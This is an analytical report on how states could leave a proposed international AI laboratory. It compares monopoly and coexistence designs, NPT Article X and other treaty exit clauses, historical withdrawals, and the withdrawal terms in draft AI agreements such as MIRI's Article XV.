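# Leaving an international AI laboratory: withdrawal rights and breakout risk when the lab is a monopoly and when national labs continue

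## Two designs for an international AI laboratory, and the ways a state can leave

An international AI laboratory is a proposed institution in which several states would jointly build the most capable AI systems. Advocates often compare it with CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and run together, or with Intelsat, through which governments built a shared satellite network from the 1960s on. Their main argument is that companies and countries racing one another have reasons to skimp on safety, while a joint project far ahead of everyone else could go slowly without losing its lead. Others argue that a joint laboratory would help mid-sized countries, which cannot build such systems alone and would otherwise have to rent them from the United States or China.

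A state considering whether to join an international AI laboratory will want to know what happens if it later leaves. That depends greatly on whether the founders require members to shut down their own work on the most advanced AI or let them continue it alongside the joint laboratory. A departing member that had shut down its work would have only what it could rebuild, while one that had continued would already have a working program, though the other members would have had to accept the risks of that program throughout its membership.

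As of late 2026, diplomacy has produced no treaty and no laboratory of either design. After a Washington summit in September, the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the two presidents parted without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The governments were still developing the channel in mid-November (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*). The newest step is an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, which the US Treasury Secretary described after a further meeting in Shenzhen (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

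### What a frontier program consists of

A frontier program consists of the chips, data centres, power, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), methods and staff that a state or its companies use to train the most capable AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists the core inputs more briefly as compute, talent and data. The longer list is more useful for analysing exit because a state can lose or keep each item separately. A state may mothball its data centres and still hold the weights of its last model, or use the data centres for other purposes while its researchers move abroad.

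A frontier AI program depends on its people as well as its chips and data. Abecassis and colleagues observe that leading laboratories protect their methods as trade secrets and seldom patent them, so the people who work in a program hold much of its knowledge. They also suggest that Meta has struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant chips and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. They reserve the term "frontier AI states" for countries that can develop, deploy and continuously advance frontier models on their own. Continuous advance takes more than one large training run, along with many smaller experiments and a good deal of failure.

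### Monopoly and coexistence

In a monopoly design, only the joint laboratory may develop frontier AI, and members close or forgo their own frontier programs. In a coexistence design, members keep their national frontier programs, with or without a cap, alongside the joint laboratory. Both definitions need a threshold above which AI counts as "frontier". Most drafters base it on training compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run.

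The popular label "CERN for AI" does not identify a particular design. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, the Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under that name, including a safety-testing institute, a scheme for European computing capacity and a joint project to build frontier models. The two designs also share many practical problems. For example, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) draws lessons in governance and security from high-containment biological laboratories, and a joint laboratory would need those lessons whether or not its members kept their own programs. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage lists open details of any such project. The most important one here is how far the project would consolidate AI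 development and how far it would complement work that continues alongside it.

In most cases, the design is a monopoly if members cannot lawfully train anything above the threshold at home without the laboratory's permission, even if countries outside the membership continue to do so.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), is the oldest of the main proposals and the purest monopoly. It proposed a single secure facility with the sole right to train advanced models, and a global moratorium on all other training above a threshold. Signatories would enforce the moratorium first by making cloud-computing companies block large runs, and later by tracking chips. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which suited the models of 2023, and expected to lower it as algorithms improved. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging,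 would stay legal everywhere. The restrictions would extend beyond signatories. States that refused to sign, and signatories that broke the rules, would face export controls on advanced chips, their designs and the equipment for making them. A state that left would presumably face the same controls as one that had never joined. The proposal leaves aside the politics of these measures.

A more recent plan keeps the monopoly but drops universal membership. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, sketches an "Intelsat for AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.) The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea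 and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project, which would make it a monopoly. However, the draft treaty text turns this ban into a licence requirement. A member may train above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval, and under oversight to check that the model does not gain a meaningful ability to automate AI research. This threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's, so a member could lawfully keep a national program that Hausenloy and colleagues would have outlawed.

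Countries outside the Forethought project would have made no commitments to it, so the plan uses trade to influence them. Those that refrain from frontier training count as "in good standing" and receive benefits, while the rest lose all AI-related trade. A large country could decide to accept that loss. China, for example, which the plan encourages to join but does not count among the founders, might keep its own program and go without the trade. The project would then have a monopoly only among its members, and the rival program outside would give them a strong reason to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats such a case as representative, with a state outside the agreement that used to lag far behind obtaining enough chips to train at the treaty limit.

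Finke also describes how a monopoly could form later. The parties would first agree to limit training compute, and creating a global AI project would be one of the conditions for relaxing that limit. The project could then exceed the original limit while everyone else stayed under it. Finke doubts that many governments would work towards this, since the project could become powerful compared with any single signatory.

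Some designs fall between monopoly and coexistence because they leave other frontier projects legal but make them hard to run in practice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that gradually absorbs other developers without banning any. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps at some point only to it, so that the number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. Training a frontier model outside the partnership would remain legal, but hardly anyone could do it, and a state that left would have no chips. Brundage imagines a similar drift, in which companies and countries first cooperate on secure data centres, then on safety research, and only later pool their most advanced work, with "soft pressure to consolidate" growing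 along the way. A member might thus join a coexistence design and some years later find itself in something close to a monopoly, without having signed a new agreement.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose a version of the coexistence design. They would merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one (their example is OpenAI and DeepSeek), and both governments would channel their AI investment into the result. Each country would get its own version of every model, and the two would split the chips for running them about equally. Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because they think AI is too valuable to civilian life for any state to give up. They also propose no ban on other laboratories, relying instead on the joint laboratory's performance. They argue that as long as it is the best in the world, neither country needs to fear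 what the other builds elsewhere.

The plan is attractive, but it doesn't forbid either country from trying to overtake the joint laboratory with a national effort. Goldstein and Salib object to a simpler scheme, in which the two countries would only swap models, because one could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. A joint laboratory removes that worry only while no national effort overtakes it. The plan relies on how the two governments spend their money to restrain national efforts, and either government can change that in a budget.

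The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose differs most from MAGIC. It would unite "bridge powers", countries with real strength in AI that are too small to sustain frontier development alone. Members would pool compute, talent and data, and the partnership would forbid nothing. The United States and China would continue as before, so the national programs that coexist with this laboratory would mostly belong to non-members. Abecassis and colleagues use figures that give the United States about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 (one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip), China 231,000, and the other G7 countries together 79,000. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Members would remain free to run national frontier programs but would have very little of the compute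 and money needed. A country could leave without breaking any rule, but it would again have to choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind, the same choice that led it to join.

### Four ways of leaving

How a state leaves an agreement determines how much warning the other members get and what the departing state takes with it. In the cases below, the treaty both sets up a joint laboratory and limits what AI systems members may train at home.

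A state withdraws lawfully when it follows the treaty's withdrawal clause, which sets out when and how a party may leave, or when all the other parties consent. For example, a member might lose a vote on releasing a new model and conclude that the project no longer serves it. It would give notice, keep paying its share and admitting inspectors until the notice period ended, and only then begin a large training run at home. Finke recounts how the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on missile defences, this way in 2002.

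In an open breach, a state openly stops complying while the treaty still binds it. A member might announce that it will exceed the training limit this month, send the inspectors home and accuse the others of having cheated first. Russia came close to this when it suspended its part in New START, a treaty with the United States on strategic nuclear weapons, before the treaty expired, and alleged American non-compliance. Governments sometimes disagree about whether a departure is a lawful withdrawal or a breach. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 2003. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as in violation.

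A state that violates the agreement in secret does not formally withdraw. For example, a member might keep its seat on the laboratory's board while a company under its control trains a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre. Brundage adds that such a member could use its votes to slow the joint project and give its own project time to catch up. Finke cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, because Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation of it while he was president of Russia.

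The fourth way to leave is seizure, which is open mainly to the host state, where the joint laboratory's data centres stand. For example, once the laboratory finishes a model that can do most AI research unaided, the host's security forces could take over the data centres and expel the foreign staff. Forethought explicitly warns that the United States might do this, and proposes kill switches and split model weights as safeguards. The treaties in Finke's survey offer no close parallel, because limits on missiles, warships or emissions create no joint facility to seize. Unlike the other three ways of leaving, seizure both gives the remaining members a new competitor and takes away what they had built.

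A government can combine these. It might prepare in secret for a year and then give lawful notice on the day it is ready. The notice period would then protect the other states much less than its length suggests, because breakout, the move from restrained activity to building the forbidden capability, can begin before the government gives notice.

Not all four ways of leaving are possible under every design, because a state can commit a secret violation only if there is a rule to break. Under coexistence without a cap, a member that secretly builds a better model at home may have broken no promise, except perhaps one about sharing or funding. In Goldstein and Salib's plan, that legal act would do the same damage as cheating under a monopoly.

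### Leaving the laboratory and leaving the ban

A state that leaves can end its membership of the laboratory, its duty not to do frontier work outside it, or both.

Under coexistence without a cap, a state that leaves gives up only its membership. It stops paying, loses its share of future models and continues its own program. If the members have also agreed on a cap, a state can quit the laboratory and still respect the cap, or renounce the cap and ask to stay in the laboratory. Its partners may dislike either choice, but each makes sense as a policy. Similarly, a country could leave a joint space station and remain party to a treaty on weapons in orbit.

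A monopoly ties membership in the laboratory to the ban on national programs, because each member gives up its own program in return for a share in the only one left. A state that leaves the laboratory and honours the ban has no program of its own and no vote over the one that exists. Under Forethought's plan, such a state would in effect be a non-member in good standing. It would have restricted access to models, the right to trade in AI products, a portion of the 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries in good standing, and a promise that members will not use AI against its sovereignty. But the remaining members decide by a two-thirds majority who is in good standing, and the departed state has no vote in that decision.

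The opposite case, in which a state restarts its own program and keeps its seat, could hardly last. The state would be learning from the laboratory while competing with it, and the other members would have to expel that state or restart their own programs.

Drafters could separate membership in the laboratory from the ban on national frontier training by writing two treaties. In the phased version that Finke describes, the limit on training comes first and the joint project later, so a state could legally resign from the project alone. This probably wouldn't help much in practice. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, and a state that may leave the laboratory but not the ban would have very little, because it would have lost its influence over frontier AI and could not lawfully build any. Under a monopoly, then, a government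 that seriously considers withdrawing will consider leaving both, which brings back the national frontier development that the other members closed their own programs to prevent.

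## The right to withdraw: NPT Article X and how states have used such clauses

A government that wants to leave a joint laboratory lawfully will look first at the treaty's withdrawal clause. Most arms control treaties follow one pattern for this clause, and Article X of the NPT is the most famous example. Under the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all parties have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. For the states without weapons, this bargain resembles the design in which the joint AI laboratory is a monopoly.

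### Article X, phrase by phrase

The right to withdraw takes up three sentences of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Most of the wording comes from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That treaty's exit clause, reproduced in UK Parliament's *HC Deb 25 July 1963 vol 681 c1962* (1963), contains the same appeal to sovereignty, grounds for withdrawal and three-month notice period. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), the NPT's drafters added the requirements that a withdrawing party also notify the UN Security Council and state its reasons.

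Article X gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", so a state can leave without a vote, a court ruling or the other parties' consent.

A party may leave "if it decides" that the grounds exist, which makes this what lawyers call a self-judging clause. Other governments can dispute the reasons, and the general duty to apply treaties in good faith still holds, but nobody has the power under the treaty to reject a notice. In 1993 the United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons met the test, but they could do nothing more under Article X.

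Article X allows a state to withdraw over "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty". A neighbour's secret bomb would plainly qualify, while a trade quarrel or a change of government should not. Many real cases, such as the general hostility of a nuclear-armed rival, fall in between. The events need not involve a breach of the treaty, but they must already have happened, because the clause covers events that "have jeopardized" the country's interests. On a strict reading, a government that only expects a rival to pull ahead next year has no grounds yet.

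The treaty does not define "supreme interests". The phrase suggests national survival or something close to it, but the withdrawing state decides whether its own situation qualifies, so the threshold is mostly political. Its leaders must publicly declare that the country's most vital interests are at stake, then defend that claim to allies and voters.

A withdrawing state must notify all other parties and the Security Council three months in advance. (Finke's survey of treaties mistakenly gives six months.) The Council cannot cancel a withdrawal under Article X, but under the UN Charter it can treat the situation as a threat to peace and impose sanctions, and the three months give it some time to do so. Any of its five permanent members, which are also the five states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, can veto such a step.

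### The rules for a treaty without an exit clause

If a laboratory's founders wrote no withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties would apply. The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. It does not formally govern older treaties such as the NPT, but courts and governments regard most of its exit rules as customary law that binds all states.

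Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all parties. Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties can be shown to have intended a right to leave or the nature of the treaty implies one. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed, and it remained a party. If a joint laboratory's treaty had no exit clause, a member would have a better argument for leaving than North Korea had, since states regularly leave cooperative projects, but its partners would have strong reasons to contest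 it.

Article 62 allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke suggests that a state outside an AI agreement could trigger this article if it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have. That seems doubtful, because people who write about such agreements already discuss this danger, and a party could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen it. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary out of a dam treaty with Slovakia on this ground, holding that advances in environmental knowledge since the 1970s had not been completely unforeseen. A party that pointed to rapid progress in AI would face the same objection.

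Under Article 70, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty, but rights, obligations and legal situations that arose while it was a party remain. A member that owes two years of contributions still owes them, and a state that cheated before leaving remains responsible for having cheated. The article preserves only what the treaty created, so it does not require a departing state to return equipment or stop using what it learned unless the treaty already did.

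### How states have used their exit rights

| Treaty | Exit terms | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | No exit before the end of 1936; two years' notice; no reasons needed | Japan gave notice in December 1934; the treaty ended for all parties on 31 December 1936 |
| NPT (1968) | Supreme interests; three months' notice | North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it in June, and announced its exit again in January 2003 |
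| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Supreme interests; six months' notice | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Supreme interests; three months' notice | No party has left |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Supreme interests; six months' notice | The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left in August 2019 |
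| New START (2010) | Supreme interests; three months' notice | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023; the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Supreme interests; twelve months' notice; no exit during an armed conflict | No party has left |

Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty is the oldest of these cases and the most orderly. The treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and Japan resented its smaller quota. Japanese designers drew the first plans for the battleship *Yamato* in 1935, during the two-year notice period, and a shipyard laid the keel in November 1937. The other navies also used the notice period to prepare. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended. It could do this because the treaty had limited its fleet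 without closing its shipyards, and because Japan's notice released every member at once. Under the NPT, one state's departure leaves the others bound unless they withdraw too. The founders of an AI monopoly would have to choose between these rules. If one member's exit released all the others, they could respond quickly, but a single government could end the whole arrangement.

North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA had asked to inspect two undeclared sites. The Security Council urged it to reconsider, the United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving. As Finke reports, it cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. It also argued that only one day of the notice period remained, because the rest had run in 1993.

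The dispute over whether North Korea left validly begins with that calculation. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no provision for suspending a notice and resuming it ten years later. Critics therefore hold that North Korea owed a fresh three months' notice, though even then its withdrawal would have taken effect in April 2003. Critics also object that North Korea was already violating its inspection agreement and should not have been able to escape by leaving. This objection is stronger morally than legally, because Article X does not make compliance a condition of withdrawal. The other parties have never settled the matter, and the weapons program went ahead in the meantime. Chairs of NPT meetings have kept North Korea's nameplate themselves, so that nobody has to decide whether to put it on the table. After the country's first nuclear test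 in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its "announcement of withdrawal", a wording that avoids the question of whether the withdrawal had taken effect.

The American exit from the ABM Treaty was lawful by almost any standard. President George W. Bush did not accuse Russia of a breach. According to Finke, the public justification was that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, and that circumstances had changed since the Soviet collapse. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but did not contest the right to make it. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia responded by declaring that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads. Building the defences took longer than leaving the treaty. Work on missile silos in Alaska began within days of the exit, but the first interceptor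 was not installed until July 2004.

The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, saying that Russia had built one. Russia denied this. Sixteen days after the exit, the United States tested a cruise missile that the treaty had banned. It could test one so soon because the Pentagon had begun research in 2017, which was lawful because the treaty banned production and flight tests but not research. If a treaty limits only the final steps, a state can lawfully prepare for a long time before it withdraws.

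Russia could have left New START on three months' notice. Instead, it suspended its participation, which the treaty does not provide for, and promised to keep respecting the limits on warheads. The suspension ended inspections but left Russia able to resume participation later. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. Neither government formally withdrew before the treaty expired.

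Stricter exit terms can encourage states to improvise in this way. Under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which were at peace but alarmed by Russia, gave notice in 2025 and left after the required six months. Ukraine had the most urgent reason to leave, but it could not withdraw this way because it was at war, so it declared the treaty suspended.

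No state has used the exit clause of the Biological Weapons Convention. Moscow stayed in the treaty while secretly violating it, as Yeltsin later admitted. Even an easy lawful exit does not appeal to a government that gains more from its partners' continued restraint than from being free to act openly.

### Iran's threats to leave the NPT

Iran may become the second state to invoke Article X, and it could point to more obviously extraordinary events than North Korea did. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war on 28 February 2026. After the first attacks, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and Iran has restricted inspections since. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution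 referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran denies any non-compliance and blames the attacks for the lack of access. Although Iran remains a party to the treaty, other states have already lost much of the information they would lose if it withdrew.

As of late November, Iran had threatened to leave but had not given notice. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the government had not decided and that its decision would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)). Members of parliament have been more eager to leave. Vesti.az's *Меджлис Ирана рассмотрит девять проектов о выходе из ДНЯО* (2026) counts nine withdrawal bills and quotes a deputy who alleges that Iran's enemies use inspection findings to choose their targets. On 23 November the head of the parliament's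 security committee said that deputies had registered the bills and would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed (RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026)). If Iran had given notice that day, the treaty would have bound it until late February 2027. Melnikova (2026) writes in *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* that Russia and China do not support an exit.

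In Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), the Iranian deputy Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani argues that Iran should leave the treaty only once it has a nuclear weapon, because merely announcing or debating an exit has harmful consequences. Under any notice period, a state that gives notice honestly invites sanctions or attack before it has gained anything by leaving, and a longer period prolongs that exposure. Longer notice therefore gives the other parties better protection against a state that follows the rules, but it also gives a state that might not follow them more reason to prepare in secret first.

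### Leaving with what membership provided

The best-known weakness of the NPT is that a state can acquire nuclear technology as a member in good standing, then leave and use it for weapons. Article IV entitles all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Under inspection, a member may lawfully learn to enrich uranium for power stations, train engineers and build up a stock of material. The machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for a bomb. The state can then withdraw with three months' notice. Its standard inspection agreement with the IAEA lasts only as long as its NPT membership, so when the notice expires, the inspectors lose their right to enter and the state keeps its machines, material and engineers.

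No state has yet followed this route exactly. North Korea comes nearest, but it built its plutonium-producing reactor largely by itself, from a public British design. It gained mostly time and diplomatic cover from membership, rather than equipment. The weakness still troubles governments because several members without nuclear weapons have nuclear industries advanced enough to follow the route quickly.

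After North Korea withdrew, governments and experts proposed three kinds of remedy. The first would require a departing state to return or dismantle the equipment and material that other countries had supplied for peaceful use. The second would continue inspections of everything a state had acquired as a member, even after it left. The third would have the Security Council meet automatically on any notice of withdrawal, judge the stated reasons and decide on a response before the three-month notice period ended.

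The Council took up all of these in Resolution 1887 in 2009, but in weak terms. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirmed that a departing state remains responsible for earlier violations. It urged supplier countries to require continued inspections in their export contracts, and encouraged them to include a right of return. Some suppliers do, including the United States, which generally reserves the right to demand its nuclear exports back if the buyer ends its inspection agreement. Such contracts bind only the states that sign them, and cover only what the supplier delivered, not machines that a country has built for itself.

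The remedies did not become general obligations, partly because the NPT is very hard to amend. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear powers and every party that sits on the IAEA's board at the time. A majority that includes those same states must then ratify it. Even then, it binds only the parties that have ratified it, so a government that wanted to keep its options open could decline to ratify it. The conferences that review the treaty every five years work by consensus, which gives each participant a veto in practice. Many non-aligned states saw the proposals as a rewriting of Article X that would add burdens for countries without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers made little progress on disarmament. The 2010 review conference could agree only to record that views diverged.

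The drafters of a new treaty could avoid this obstacle by settling the terms of withdrawal before anyone joins. A harder problem is that much of what a member could take from an AI laboratory would be knowledge, which, unlike equipment, cannot be returned to its supplier.

### Whether a way out makes states readier to join

A generous exit clause weakens the restraint that a treaty imposes, but drafters usually include one because states will not join without it. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines this idea alongside the exit terms of actual agreements. Koremenos's wider research covers agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn at random from the UN Treaty Series, the register of the world's treaties. Random sampling keeps a few notorious exits from dominating the results.

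Finke calculates that a notice period of four months would fall at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so about 62 of them require longer notice. The NPT's three months is therefore short for an international agreement, even though the treaty deals with nuclear weapons.

A right to leave can make a government more willing to join a treaty, because it cannot know how the treaty will suit it in twenty years and the right protects it if the treaty turns out badly. But the government also worries that other members will take the benefits and leave when their turn comes to bear the costs. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, treats notice periods as a guard against such opportunism. On this view, the best terms for attracting members combine a right to leave with long notice. Peacock et al. (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect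 multilateral environmental agreement*, apply the same reasoning to environmental treaties, where states are strongly tempted to leave the work to others.

The NPT's history gives the claim some support. Italy and West Germany, both capable of building weapons, resisted a permanent commitment in the 1960s. The final text had the exit clause and an initial term of twenty-five years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. Both countries joined. By 1995 most of the parties had come to rely on the treaty, and they extended it indefinitely. The Paris Agreement on climate change also fits. The United States has joined it, left, returned and given notice of withdrawal again, and it might never have entered an agreement that was harder to leave.

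Other cases fit less well with the claim that exit clauses encourage states to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, although it lets members leave on three months' notice. No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which also has an exit clause. Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, whose Charter has no exit clause. Such a clause is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to bring states in. But counting members is a poor test, because drafters tend to offer exits where they expect reluctance, which can make the clauses look less effective than they are. The claim holds up best for states that could build what the treaty forbids and are unsure about giving it up. In AI those would be the United States and China, without which a monopoly would have little point.

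How much a notice period reassures other members also depends on how long it takes to build what the treaty forbids. After America's six months' notice under the ABM Treaty ended, it needed two more years to install its first missile interceptor, so other governments could watch the system take shape. After the INF exit, the comparable interval was sixteen days. A joint laboratory that adopted the same six-month notice period could therefore get much or little protection from it.

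Finke is sceptical of exit clauses and would leave one out of an AI agreement if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversies over the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The Washington treaty is an odd precedent for omitting an exit clause, because any party could end it after fourteen years without giving a reason, and Japan did so at the first opportunity. It is better evidence for barring withdrawal during a treaty's early years and requiring long notice afterwards. Five rival naval powers accepted those terms in 1922, though battleships took years to build and governments could see their rivals building them.

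## Withdrawal terms in draft AI agreements

Finke observes that most people who write about AI agreements have concentrated on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would loosen or end. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares recent proposals on thresholds, regulation, legal form and tasks such as auditing and verification, but has no heading for withdrawal.

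Four published texts are specific enough to compare. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Finke recommends exit terms without drafting a full treaty. Forethought's plain-English treaty is the only one of the four that would set up a joint laboratory from the start, and it has no withdrawal article.

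| Text | Grounds | Notice | Duties during notice | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti: compute cap | Supreme interests, with a statement of the events | Six months | No special duties | Free of the treaty, with its hardware |
| Scher and colleagues: halt | Supreme interests, no statement of the events | Twelve months | Remove or disable chip clusters and chipmaking equipment; help inspectors certify the result | Non-party without AI chips, exposed to "Protective Actions" |
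| Finke: compute limit | Extraordinary events | Four months | None proposed | Left open |
| Forethought: joint project | No withdrawal article | None | None | Left open |

### Article XV of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft proposes a halt and would not create a joint laboratory. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²² and restrict research that could lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues reject a joint global project for now because they say nobody, including an international body, knows how to make ASI safe. They mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the halt, perhaps decades later.

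A monopoly, which also bans frontier training at home, would still face the same exit problem. Its members would probably keep large data centres to run the laboratory's models, and a member that left with its chips could start training. The remaining members would be better placed than under a halt, since they would still have a working laboratory with a lead. They could accept a milder exit clause than MIRI's if they mainly feared that a rival would overtake them. Their lead would help much less if, like MIRI, they feared that any careless project could cause a catastrophe.

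Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration and grants a right to withdraw in nearly the same words as NPT Article X, but it omits the NPT's requirements to inform the Security Council and to state reasons. A departing state must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections.

During those twelve months, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must either move all "covered chip clusters" and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad under approved control or make them permanently inoperable. A covered cluster is any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A departing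 state would therefore lose practically every data centre that could train modern AI or run it for the state's hospitals, banks and software companies.

The duty would also disrupt the coalition if certain members left. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands gave notice, Article XV would seem to require it to send such machines abroad or destroy them, and the remaining members would have to find another place for an industry they all depend on.

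The certification also covers the use of existing models. Members may keep using these models, including those trained above the new limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 (roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Read literally, the certification would require a departing state to lose the ability to run them.

Once it has left, the state is a non-party, which Article I denies any AI chips that could contribute to ASI without supervision. The state also remains exposed to Protective Actions under Article XII. If there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is developing ASI or is about to start, a member may act to prevent it. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, if the action is necessary and proportionate.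 They must publish their purpose and their conditions for stopping, and may not use the action to annex territory or change a government.

MIRI's version of the NPT's withdrawal clause, Article X, strips a state of its capacity before it leaves, whereas the original lets the state keep everything it has built. MIRI argues that a departing state is an "outsized risk" because the coalition would include the countries that hold most of the world's AI hardware. Scher and colleagues add that if one country left to race, others might follow. They acknowledge finding no close precedent for the duty to disarm. Some proposals would make states leaving the NPT return imported equipment, but MIRI's clause also covers whatever a state has designed, built and paid for itself.

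### The earlier version of the clause

An earlier version of *Article XV* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares from which the MIRI draft takes its argument. The grounds for withdrawal, the notice period and the duty to disarm are the same. As in the MIRI draft, the website's *Article I* reserves AI chips for parties, and its *Article XII* appeals to pre-emptive self-defence. The MIRI draft replaces "Treaty" with "Agreement", and changes "shall" to "will" in the sentence that grants the right to leave. Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for binding duties. In both versions, the departing state "shall" cooperate with inspectors but "will" remove its chips, so a government could argue that it is not bound to remove them.

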